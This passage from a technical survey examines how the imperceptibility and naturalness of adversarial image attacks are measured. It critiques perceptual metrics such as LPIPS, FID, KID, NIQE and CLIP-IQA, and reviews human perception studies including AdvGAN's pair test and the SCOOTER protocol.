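LipSim's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the brightening in the example has an L2 norm of about 24, while LipSim's distance can never exceed 2, so the guarantee allows any score. It keeps the change in the score below 0.1 only if the brightening is less than a tenth of one level. LipSim may still be steadier than DreamSim in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this at a budget of 16.

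Most attacks on classifiers aren't designed to fool LPIPS, so these results don't invalidate every published LPIPS score. They matter most in two situations. If LPIPS is part of a generator's training loss, the generator may learn to make visible changes that LPIPS misses, so a low score is poor evidence that the images look unchanged. The opposite error is possible when the surrogate classifier is also the LPIPS backbone. LTP trains its generator to disrupt the middle features of a network such as VGG-16, and LPIPS with VGG measures changes in much the same features, so it may overstate how visible the perturbation is. In both cases, the remedy is to use a measure that played no part in the training.

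### Choosing a set of measures

For a bounded perturbation, a paper should first report the largest pixel change in the saved files, to confirm that the attack stayed within its budget. PSNR shows how much of that budget the attack used. SSIM helps measure grain on smooth surfaces, and is better than MS-SSIM when the perturbation is fine noise. LPIPS and DISTS cover patterns that the simpler measures weight poorly, and the paper should name the backbone, weights version and image size used to compute them. Reporting the worst 5% of images alongside the average shows whether an attack is obvious on a few of them.

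The learned measures have no absolute scale, so a few reference points make their scores easier to interpret. The tester can add random noise to copies of the same photographs at the same budget, compress other copies as JPEGs at a stated quality, and score them all in the same way. An LPIPS of 0.15 means little alone, but it is more informative if compression that nobody objects to scores 0.05, or if random noise scores 0.30.

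Recolouring needs different measures, because PSNR and the L-infinity norm will be poor even when the result looks ordinary, and greyscale SSIM will be excellent even when the colour change is blatant. CIEDE2000 suits this best as the main measure, reported as both an average and a high percentile over the altered region. SSIM is still useful for checking that the attack left shapes and textures alone. For the green wall, the two measures show that the structure is intact and the colour has moved by about 15 CIEDE2000 units.

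Most pixel-by-pixel comparisons are unreliable when an image has been reshaped. Suppose the example photograph has fine texture, so that neighbouring pixels have a correlation of only 0.7. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, gives an MSE of 240 and an SSIM of 0.72. The MSE is about as bad as the grain's, and the SSIM is worse. For an attack such as stAdv, the most direct measures are the average and largest distance that pixels moved, and how much that distance varies between neighbours, because uneven movement bends straight lines. ST-LPIPS and complex-wavelet SSIM, a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, are reasonable additions.

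Full-reference measures compare an image with its original, so they don't suit an image that never had one. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies seven of them to several attacks, including NatADiff, which creates each image from a class label. The paper notes that NatADiff's scores compare two different images of the same class. A low PSNR therefore shows only that the two images differ, as two photographs of goldfish would.

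## Measuring whether a set of images looks real without the originals

Like images created from random numbers, altered photographs need a measure of naturalness, because someone who comes across one online will usually never see the original. Distribution measures test naturalness for a whole set of images, and no-reference measures test it for one image at a time.

### How FID works

The usual distribution measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate GANs. The computation has three steps:

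1. Run every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep the 2,048 features that it computes just before the class scores.
2. For each set, compute the average of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. These define a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two Gaussians.

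With $\mu$ for the averages, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrices, and $R$ and $G$ for the real and generated sets,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_R - \mu_G\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit.

Suppose there were only one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real set, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the generated set. The covariance matrices are then just the variances, 1 and 4:

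$$\text{FID} = (0-1)^2 + 1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

This distance depends on both the means and the spread, so FID penalizes a set with the wrong amount of variety even if every image in it looks real. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, give an example with StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces and has a setting that trades variety for cleaner faces. The cleaner faces had a worse FID (21.8) than the more varied ones (2.65), which had more visible faults. Alfarra and colleagues count this against FID. The result is arguably right for a measure of whole sets, but it means that a low FID can't establish that people would accept each image as natural.

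### Why 1,000 images are too few

If two sets of photographs come from the same source, the true distance between their distributions is zero. Any two finite samples will differ a little by chance, and since FID can't be negative, these differences can only raise it above zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

The bias is worst for small sets because the covariance matrix is so large. With 2,048 features, it has 2,098,176 different entries, but 1,000 images provide only 2,048,000 numbers to estimate them from. Also, 1,000 points can vary around their average in at most 999 directions, so the estimated matrix shows no variation in at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions, although real photographs do vary in them.

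*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian features the worst-case bias grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. Across seven image generators, the average error was 0.63 with 50,000 images and 3.6 with 10,000, measured against corrected estimates from 300,000 images. If the error scales as 1/n, it would be about 36 with 1,000 images, though this scaling becomes unreliable when there are fewer images than features.

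*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias also depends on the generator, so using equal numbers of images for every attack doesn't solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the better FID depended on how many images they used. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 10 and a bias of 40,000 divided by the number of images, while B has a true FID of 11 and a bias of 20,000 divided by that number. B appears better with 10,000 images (13 against 14), but A appears better with 50,000 (10.8 against 11.4).

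To correct for sample size, Chong and Forsyth compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line against one over the sample size, and use it to estimate FID for an infinite sample. If FID is 8 with 10,000 images and 6.5 with a separate set of 20,000, the simplest version gives 2 × 6.5 − 8 = 5. Chen and colleagues fit a curve instead of a line, which cuts the average error at 10,000 images from 3.6 to 0.14. Another of their corrections works best at 50,000 images but has an error above 100 at 10,000, so the correction has to suit the sample size. They didn't test any of these corrections on 1,000 images.

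Attack papers often report FID on 1,000 images. Dai and colleagues do so, but warn that FID is sensitive to sample size and preprocessing on small adversarial sets. They report 40.9 for PGD, which is probably the distance between the altered photographs and their own originals. If so, the 40.9 isn't comparable with an FID that uses a separate set of photographs. An unaltered set compared with its own originals scores exactly 0, because the two samples share the same chance features. Using the originals this way removes much of the sampling problem, but FID then no longer tests whether the images look real without them.

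### An attack can change FID without changing what people see

FID is computed from a classifier's features, and adversarial images are designed to disturb classifiers. An attack may therefore change the features a lot without making a difference that people can see. A change that is obvious to people can also leave the features almost unchanged.

Alfarra and colleagues produced both failures deliberately. They first altered ImageNet photographs to move each one's Inception features as far as possible from their original values. With changes of at most 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, FID rose from 0 to 7,929. Halving that limit still gave an FID of 3,013. They then started from random noise and adjusted it until its features matched those of a real photograph. The resulting images still looked like noise, but the set's FID was 1.05. Chong and Forsyth measured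 9.9 for BigGAN, a GAN that produces recognizable ImageNet-style pictures.

These are worst cases, because Alfarra and colleagues attacked the network that computes FID, Inception-v3. Most attacks on classifiers target a different network. But Inception-v3 is also one of the standard networks for testing transfer, and images that transfer well to it must have changed its output and probably its last features too. A high FID may therefore partly reflect successful transfer.

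Dai and colleagues' results for seven iterative attacks at a budget of 16 fit this suspicion. DIM combines DI with momentum, GRA is another attack that stabilizes the gradient, and MDCSMEF adds MDCSMI's adaptive step to MEF. The success rate is an average over eight classifiers, including the surrogate. NIQE and CLIP-IQA are no-reference scores, explained below.

| Attack | Success rate | FID (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) |
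|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 40.9 | 8.29 | 0.552 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 59.9 | 13.08 | 0.513 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 73.3 | 23.74 | 0.488 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 76.4 | 10.34 | 0.499 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 97.5 | 7.88 | 0.524 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 112.3 | 7.08 | 0.542 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 143.2 | 6.75 | 0.526 |

Ranking the seven attacks by FID gives exactly the same order as ranking them by success rate. MDCSMEF has a much worse FID than MDCSMI, even though its images are closer to the originals by PSNR (28.1 against 25.6 decibels) and LPIPS (0.214 against 0.343). But seven attacks are too few to establish whether FID reflects attack success rather than how natural the images look. Attacks that transfer well may also create patterns that people notice, and OPS does leave visible artifacts.

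In *Adversarial Example Soups*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran ten attacks on Inception-v3 itself that changed the images by nearly the same amount. PSNR varied only from 26.5 to 27.1 decibels and LPIPS only from 0.126 to 0.139, but FID ranged from 84 to 137. FIA (137) and NAA (123) had the highest FID scores, and they are the only two of the ten attacks that aim to disrupt features inside the surrogate. This is consistent with FID responding more to the disturbed features than to anything visible, although nobody rated the images.

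FID can fall even when the success rate rises. Yang and colleagues also averaged ten adversarial versions of each photograph. For DIM, averaging raised the success rate on a group of mostly defended victims from 25.7% to 37.3% and lowered FID from 95 to 70. It also made the changes smaller, raising PSNR from 26.9 to 31.9 decibels. FID therefore depends on both the size of the changes and their effect on Inception, and the score alone can't separate the two.

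For images created from noise, the closest test is another by Alfarra and colleagues. They altered StyleGAN2's random inputs so that the features of its faces moved away from those of real faces. The resulting faces had almost the same FID at two settings but very different quality. At the setting for cleaner faces, FID rose to 34.1 and the faces still looked good. At the setting for more varied faces, it rose to 31.7 and the faces had obvious faults.

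#### An adversarially trained Inception

Alfarra and colleagues propose R-FID, which computes the same distance with an adversarially trained Inception network. When they repeated the first attack against this network with the same budget of 0.01, the score was 4.5 instead of 7,929. It rose to 92 at a budget of 0.02 and 265 at 0.03. The usual budget of 16/255, about 0.063, is larger still.

For comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 of the pixel range, which anyone would notice, had an R-FID of 61, and the strongest blur they tried had one of 89. An attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.02 scored worse than either. R-FID is far more stable than FID, but a targeted pattern can still affect it more than obvious damage does. R-FID also doesn't resolve their complaint about StyleGAN2, because it too gives the worst score to the cleaner, less varied faces.

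### Kernel distance

FID uses only averages and covariances, so it can miss other differences. Suppose one feature is −1 for half the real images and 1 for the other half, while it is 2 for one in five generated images and −0.5 for the rest. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FID is 0.

The kernel distance, usually called KID, compares images in pairs. It normally uses the same Inception features and measures the similarity of two images by $k(x, y) = (x \cdot y / d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $m$ real images $x_i$ and $n$ generated images $y_j$,

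$$\text{KID} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)}{mn}.$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets come from the same source, the terms cancel on average. In the example, the true value is 2.25 because the cube makes the measure sensitive to lopsidedness, but the measure would miss differences that appear only in higher powers.

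KID is unbiased, so its errors on samples of 1,000 images average out to zero, and a score can be slightly negative. But a single estimate may be far off, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that this high variance has kept KID from wider use. Researchers usually compute it on many random subsets and report the average and the spread. KID uses Inception's features, so an attack that disturbs Inception will disturb KID too.

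### Precision, recall, density and coverage

These four measures separate realism from variety, which FID combines. All four start with a sphere around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour.

- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's sphere.
- Recall reverses the roles. It is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around the generated images.
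- Density counts how many real spheres contain each generated image, averages the counts and divides by $k$. It can exceed 1.
- Coverage is the share of real images whose own sphere contains at least one generated image.

Suppose there is one feature, $k$ is 2, the real images are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the generated ones are at 5, 12 and 15. The real image at 10 is an outlier, so its sphere stretches from 1 to 19 to reach its second-nearest real neighbour. All three generated images fall inside that sphere, so precision is 100%. Recall is also 100%, because the generated images are far apart and their spheres are large enough to contain every real image. Density is only 0.5, because each generated image lies in one real sphere and $k$ is 2. Coverage is 25%, because the spheres of the other three real images contain no generated images. Compared with precision and recall, density and coverage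 are less affected by outliers, but they still depend on $k$ and on the number of images.

Precision and density are the relevant measures of naturalness. Recall and coverage can show that a generator keeps producing the same few images, as a search over a GAN's random inputs might. For altered photographs, the reference set shouldn't contain the originals, because an altered photograph will often fall inside the sphere around its original, and precision would then be high simply because the change was small.

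### Replacing Inception with DINOv2

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (George Stein and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with people's judgements of realism in a large experiment on generated images. None agreed closely with people's judgements. FID in particular failed to reflect how realistic people found the images from diffusion models. Stein and colleagues attribute this partly to Inception and recommend features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Fazlija and colleagues cite this work when they object to papers that judge unrestricted attacks by automatic scores alone.

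One likely problem with Inception is that FID can depend too heavily on the classes it predicts. Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2023) showed that choosing generated images so that Inception's predicted classes match those of the real set can lower FID substantially without making the images any better. This matters for attacks because they aim to change the predicted class.

DINOv2 was trained without the ImageNet class labels, so an attack on an ordinary classifier affects it less directly. But Stein and colleagues studied ordinary generated images rather than adversarial ones, and DINOv2 is still a neural network that an attack can disturb. It would be a poor measure of realism for images from dSVA, for example, which trains its generator to disrupt the features of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor.

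DINOv2 doesn't remove the sampling problem either. The version that Stein and colleagues recommend has 1,024 features, which is still too many for 1,000 images. Chen and colleagues found an average error of 6.9 for the DINOv2 version of FID with 50,000 images. This can't be compared directly with the 0.63 for Inception because the two scales differ. In *Rethinking FID*, Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) change both the features and the distance, using CLIP features with a kernel distance.

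### NIQE and CLIP-IQA score one image at a time

NIQE (Natural Image Quality Evaluator) relies on a regularity in photographs. Convert a photograph to greyscale, subtract the local average brightness from each pixel, and divide by the local contrast. The resulting values follow a characteristic bell-shaped curve, and noise, blur and compression distort it. NIQE summarizes the curve's shape, and how neighbouring values relate, in 36 numbers for each patch of the image. It then compares the mean $\nu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers with those from a collection of undistorted photographs:

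$$\text{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^T \left(\frac{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu_1 - \nu_2)}.$$

Lower NIQE scores are better. NIQE doesn't use a classifier, so fooling one doesn't directly affect the score. But it doesn't measure colour or content either. Repainting the cream wall pale green, or a face green at the same brightness, would hardly change the score. A sharp photograph of a dog with five legs could get a good score.

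CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to compare the image with two opposite descriptions, normally "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the image's scaled similarities to the two texts,

$$\text{CLIP-IQA} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. For example, similarities of 24 and 23 give 0.73. With this pair of texts, the score measures general quality, so a badly lit but genuine snapshot may score lower than a polished fake. A pair such as "Natural photo." and "Synthetic photo." would test more directly whether an image looks real. CLIP-IQA would also be a poor choice for evaluating UnivIntruder, because UnivIntruder computes its perturbation from CLIP.

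In the table above, OPS has the best NIQE of the seven attacks and the worst FID. Its NIQE score doesn't show that OPS images look natural, because NIQE was designed for common kinds of damage such as blur and noise. A strong, structured perturbation may leave an image's statistics closer to those of a photograph than fine speckle does. By CLIP-IQA, PGD is best and OPS is third. All seven scores are between 0.488 and 0.552, but it is hard to tell whether that range is large or trivial without a score for the unaltered photographs.

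### The GAN's own discriminator is not an independent judge

A good score from the discriminator shows only that the training worked, because the generator was trained to fool that particular network. The same is true of a high success rate on the surrogate classifier. A weaker form of this problem arises when researchers use FID to choose which version of a generator to publish and then report that FID as evidence.

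A fairer test is to finish training the generator and then train a new network of a different design to tell the generator's images from real ones. The tester measures the new network's accuracy on images that neither network has seen. With equal numbers of real and adversarial images, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Both low and high accuracies can mislead. An accuracy near 50% could mean the new network is weak or undertrained. An accuracy near 100% could come from a regular pattern that no person would notice, or from something irrelevant, such as saving the real images as JPGs and the adversarial ones as PNGs. The test is therefore a good way to check whether software could detect the attack, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether people could.

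### What to report

A distribution score is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the following:

- The feature network, its exact weights and the layer. The paper should also say whether the attack used this network or a close relative in training, and how often the images fool it if it is a classifier. Early Inception layers have fewer features and suit small sets better, but their scores are on a different scale.
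- The number of images in each set. For FID, 50,000 is the usual number, and a smaller set needs a correction tested at that size. For 1,000 images, KID with its spread is the better choice.
- The source of the real images, and whether they include the originals. The two sets should have the same mix of classes. If a paper keeps only the images that fooled the victim, and the attack works better on some classes, FID may rise even though no image looks any less real.
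- The file format and resizing method. Inception normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and different resizing methods blur or preserve fine perturbations to different degrees. Both sets should go through the same steps.
- A real-against-real baseline, which is the score between two separate groups of real images of the same size as the tested sets. For images created from noise, ordinary images from the same GAN provide a second baseline. For altered photographs, random noise at the same budget does.

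Suppose that with 1,000 images per set, two groups of real photographs have an FID of 60, ordinary GAN images score 75 and adversarial ones score 80. Most of the 80 probably comes from the small sample, and some of the rest from the GAN. The attack itself may have added very little, even though 80 is much higher than the single-digit scores in papers on image generation.

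## How to test naturalness with people, and whether the automatic measures agree

The automatic measures stand in for people's judgement, so their scores mean little unless they match it. Tests with people need care because the results depend on the question asked, what viewers can compare the image with, and whether they make an effort.

### Five questions and what each one tests

| Question | Mainly tests | Result if people can't tell |
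|---|---|---|
| Are these two images identical? | Imperceptibility | They answer "different" no more often than for truly identical pairs |
| Which of these two versions did someone alter? | Imperceptibility | 50% correct |
| Which of these two images looks more realistic? | A mixture | 50% choose the adversarial one |
| Which of these ten images did a computer generate? | Naturalness | 10% correct |
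| Has someone modified this single image? | Naturalness | They flag it as often as a real photograph |

Answers to the third question are the hardest to interpret. If an attack makes a photograph slightly sharper, everyone may see the difference, yet half may prefer the sharper version. The altered image then scores 50%, the same as if nobody had noticed the change. Asking people which version was altered avoids this problem.

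The tester has to pair an image made from noise with an unrelated real image, as Song and colleagues did, or hide it among several real images. For *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, workers studied examples from the training set and then picked which of ten images was most likely to be generated. They would miss a perfectly realistic image 90% of the time. A miss rate of 50% would be ideal in a pair test, but here it would mean that people spotted the generated image five times as often as by guessing.

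### AdvGAN's pair test

Xiao and colleagues ran their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They altered 100 photographs with AdvGAN and showed each one beside its original for two seconds. The worker then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five per pair, and picked the altered image 49.4% of the time. The 95% interval is

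$$49.4\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.494 \times 0.506}{500}} \approx 45.0\% \text{ to } 53.8\%.$$

The paper gives a margin of 1.96 points instead of 4.4. This may be a slip, since 1.96 is the multiplier in the formula. The true interval is probably a little wider than 45.0% to 53.8%, because each worker made about ten choices and choices by the same person tend to be similar.

Suppose that workers notice the alteration in a share $d$ of the pairs, always pick the original in those, and guess in the rest. They would then choose the altered image in $(1-d)/2$ of all pairs. At the lower end of the interval, 45.0%, $d$ is 10%. The result is therefore compatible with workers noticing the alteration in up to 10% of pairs, which is still a good result for the attack.

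This conclusion depends on the workers having tried, since random clicking also gives 50%. Xiao and colleagues report no attention checks. When Liu and colleagues used Mechanical Turk for their own study, they included two identical pairs and two completely different pairs in each of 200 questionnaires. Workers answered "different" about half the time for both kinds, even though all of them had approval ratings above 95%, and the researchers stopped using the site. Without such easy pairs, there is no way to tell whether AdvGAN's workers were clicking at random four years earlier.

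The bigger limitation is the small perturbation budget, 0.01 of the pixel range. That is about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than a sixth of the 16 common in transfer tests, so the study provides no evidence about images with a budget of 16. The images also attacked only Inception-v3, the classifier the generator had trained against. The study is decent evidence that AdvGAN can fool one known classifier with changes that people rarely notice in a two-second view.

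*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* uses the same procedure, with 598 workers and three-second views. Workers chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for cAdv, which recolours a photograph, and 43.3% of the time for tAdv, which changes its texture. The paper concludes that workers had a hard time telling the images apart, but both rates are clearly below 50%. Each attack had 600 pairs with at least ten workers per pair, and 6,000 choices give a margin of only about 1.3 points. By the same calculation as before, workers noticed something in about 5% of the cAdv pairs and 13% of the tAdv pairs.

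More recent work still interprets such scores loosely. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which describes an attack on recommender systems, reports a test in which 100 volunteers judged 50 pairs, and treats a value close to 0.5 as a sign that people can't distinguish the images. Whether a value is close enough to 0.5 to support that conclusion depends on the number of choices made and on how large a difference would matter.

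### Larger budgets are easier to see

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) measures how often people detect altered images at different budgets. Its noise is meant to stop an image generator from learning a person's face from a few photographs, rather than to fool a classifier, but it has the same kind of pixel limit. At each budget, 26 volunteers compared 30 pairs of face photographs and said whether the first was altered, the second was altered, or both were the same. They identified the altered image 35.0% of the time at a budget of 4, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

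The paper calls the 35.0% chance level because there were three possible answers, but this isn't quite right because "the same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference and always said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between the two images would score about 50%. A score of 35% could also come from people who saw the noise in about a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. Separate counts of wrong guesses and "same" answers would distinguish this from guessing.

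Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot altered images, shown one at a time. Each person saw ten photographs of birds in five versions, one untouched and the others altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People nearly always missed the changes at 1, caught most of the altered images at 4, and caught over 80% at 8. The low rate at 1 shows that people weren't simply flagging every image, which would also have produced a high rate at 8. The instructions helped them by including an example with a budget of 8, and seeing the same bird five times let them compare versions.

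Whether people notice an attack depends on more than its budget. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), where guessing would score 50%, people detected two attacks no better than chance at a budget of 12 and about 60% of the time at 16, far below the 88.3% in the 2025 pair test. A third attack, Square, was easy to detect at every budget, partly because it always uses its full budget. GE-AdvGAN also uses most of its budget, so its images are probably closer to Square's in this respect than to those of the other two attacks.

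### What the viewer already knows

Liu and colleagues tested 20 attacks (in 23 versions) on six image collections, with computer science students as viewers. The students gave 30,369 judgements in 1,526 responses. One group saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three untouched images from the same collection, then judged 20 others one at a time. A third judged single images with no reference.

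False alarms are as important as detections here, because a suspicious viewer will flag more of everything. A standard way to combine the two is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of altered images that people flag, $F$ the share of untouched images that they flag, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. People who can't tell the images apart have a $d'$ of 0, however suspicious they are.

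| The viewer has | Altered images flagged | Untouched images flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 |
| Three reference images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 |

Viewers without reference images were the worst at telling altered images from unaltered ones, as measured by $d'$. They detected more of the altered images (67.9%, compared with 62.2% for viewers with references) because they flagged more images of every kind, and false alarms nearly doubled. Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against the common view that people who don't know the collection are less likely to notice attacks, but that rate doesn't account for the extra false alarms.

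The averages don't represent adversarial examples in general, because half of the 20 attacks are backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with a classifier's training so that a certain pattern later triggers a wrong label. Some of these patterns are visible patches, which people detected 92.7% of the time beside the original and 89.0% with reference images. For adversarial examples made with pixel noise, mostly at a budget of 8, people detected 62.0% beside the original and 49.4% with reference images. Viewers with reference images flagged only 12.46% of the untouched images, about a quarter of the rate for noisy ones, so the 49.4% doesn't indicate guessing, as it would in a pair test.

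Imperceptibility and naturalness can differ widely. One of the backdoors applies an Instagram colour filter, which people noticed in 98.6% of the side-by-side comparisons. When they couldn't see the original, they flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images, because photographs with such filters are common.

Results also depend on the image collection. With no reference, viewers wrongly flagged 48.8% of the untouched images from MNIST-M, a collection of digits on busy coloured backgrounds, while false alarms on ImageNet photographs stayed below 5.5% in all three groups. Noise was also harder to spot on ImageNet's complex scenes than on digits with plain backgrounds. A study that uses only small digits can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people detect changes to photographs.

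### SCOOTER's protocol

SCOOTER, the framework of Fazlija and colleagues, asks about single images and puts more effort into screening than any of the studies above. An earlier plan, by Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, had people move a slider between −100 and +100 and called for at least 600 participants per attack. The final version uses a five-point scale and 50 participants. It works as follows:

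1. Recruit people on Prolific, a site for online studies, who report normal colour vision and fluent English.
2. Show five colour-vision test images. Anyone who misreads one leaves the study. This matters because colour-blind raters would miss many recolourings and make attacks look better than they are.
3. Explain common kinds of modification, such as filters, noise and odd colours, and then show six pairs of images. Participants have to identify the modified image in at least five. The researchers made these by hand with a photo editor, so that nobody could learn the habits of a particular attack.
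4. Show 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Participants rate each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
5. Exclude anyone who fails two or more attention checks. Three of these are heavily damaged images, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

The checks removed 38 of the 128 participants in the first experiment: 17 failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and five the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out for other reasons, leaving 74. Some of those who failed the colour test never chose "I don't see a digit", so they may have been careless rather than colour-blind. Careless raters give real and altered images similar scores, which makes an attack look natural.

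The photographs come from a set of 2,966 that the victim classifier labels correctly with high confidence. Fazlija and colleagues also removed pictures with watermarks, filters or several labelled objects. The victim classifier is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255.

### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference. Failing to find one does not show that the images are indistinguishable, because the study may have been too small or too noisy. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists, and the images are judged equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject it.

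Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real photographs minus that of altered ones. SCOOTER counts the two as equivalent if $\Delta$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With an estimate $\hat\Delta$ and standard error $SE$, a large study has to pass both of these tests at the 5% level:

$$\frac{\hat\Delta + 0.2}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\hat\Delta - 0.2}{SE} < -1.645.$$

That is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for $\Delta$ to lie within the margin. Consider two imaginary studies:

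| | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.79 | No | −0.11 to 0.71 | No |
| Study B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Yes | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes |

Study A finds no significant difference, but the true difference could be as large as 0.79. Study B finds a significant difference that is too small to matter. Someone who relied on the ordinary significance test would accept the attack in study A and reject the one in study B.

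SCOOTER estimates the gap with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others and some photographs looking stranger than others.

The 0.2 margin is open to question. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and checked how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the first experiment it ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 around an overall average of 0.921, or just under 0.2 either way. So the margin reflects how much ratings vary with the choice of raters, not how large a gap would matter to someone checking images. Each experiment also had only 61 to 74 participants, so the groups overlapped heavily and their averages probably varied less than those of newly recruited groups would.

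The same procedure gives AdvGAN's pair test a 90% interval of 45.7% to 53.1%. This is within 5 points of 50%, so the result passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin if the choices were independent and the workers attentive. But nobody set that margin in advance, and people could notice the alteration in one pair out of ten without exceeding it.

### All six attacks failed

SCOOTER's main study had 346 participants and tested six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph, cAdv recolours regions with a colourization network, and NCF recolours objects with colours taken from a collection of real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. Participants rated only the images that had fooled the attacked classifier.

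| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The size of the gaps shows that people see the alterations, since they range from 1.1 to 2.7 points on a scale that spans 4 points, or from five to thirteen times the margin. Failing the test wouldn't show this by itself, because study A above also fails it. For each attack, the p-value of the test against the upper limit rounds to 1.000, so the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant.

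The participants shown AdvPP and ACA images gave real photographs the lowest ratings and also spent longer on each image. People apparently begin to doubt real photographs when the altered ones are harder to spot. Reporting only the average rating of the altered images would hide this and put SemAdv ahead of ACA, although ACA has the smaller gap between the ratings of real and altered images.

SCOOTER is a strict test because participants know that some images are modified, have just seen examples of what to look for, and compete for a place on a leaderboard. Passing it would therefore be strong evidence that an attack's images look natural. Failing it shows that alert viewers notice the alterations, though someone scrolling past the same image might not. But the gaps are so large that many of these images would probably look odd to casual viewers too.

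### Do the automatic measures agree with people?

Liu and colleagues compared their detection rates with 24 measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The table shows six of the measures, with signs arranged so that positive values mean agreement. SAM measures the angle between the two images' colour values.

| Measure | All attacks, original | All attacks, reference images | All attacks, no reference | Noise only, reference images | Noise only, no reference |
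|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

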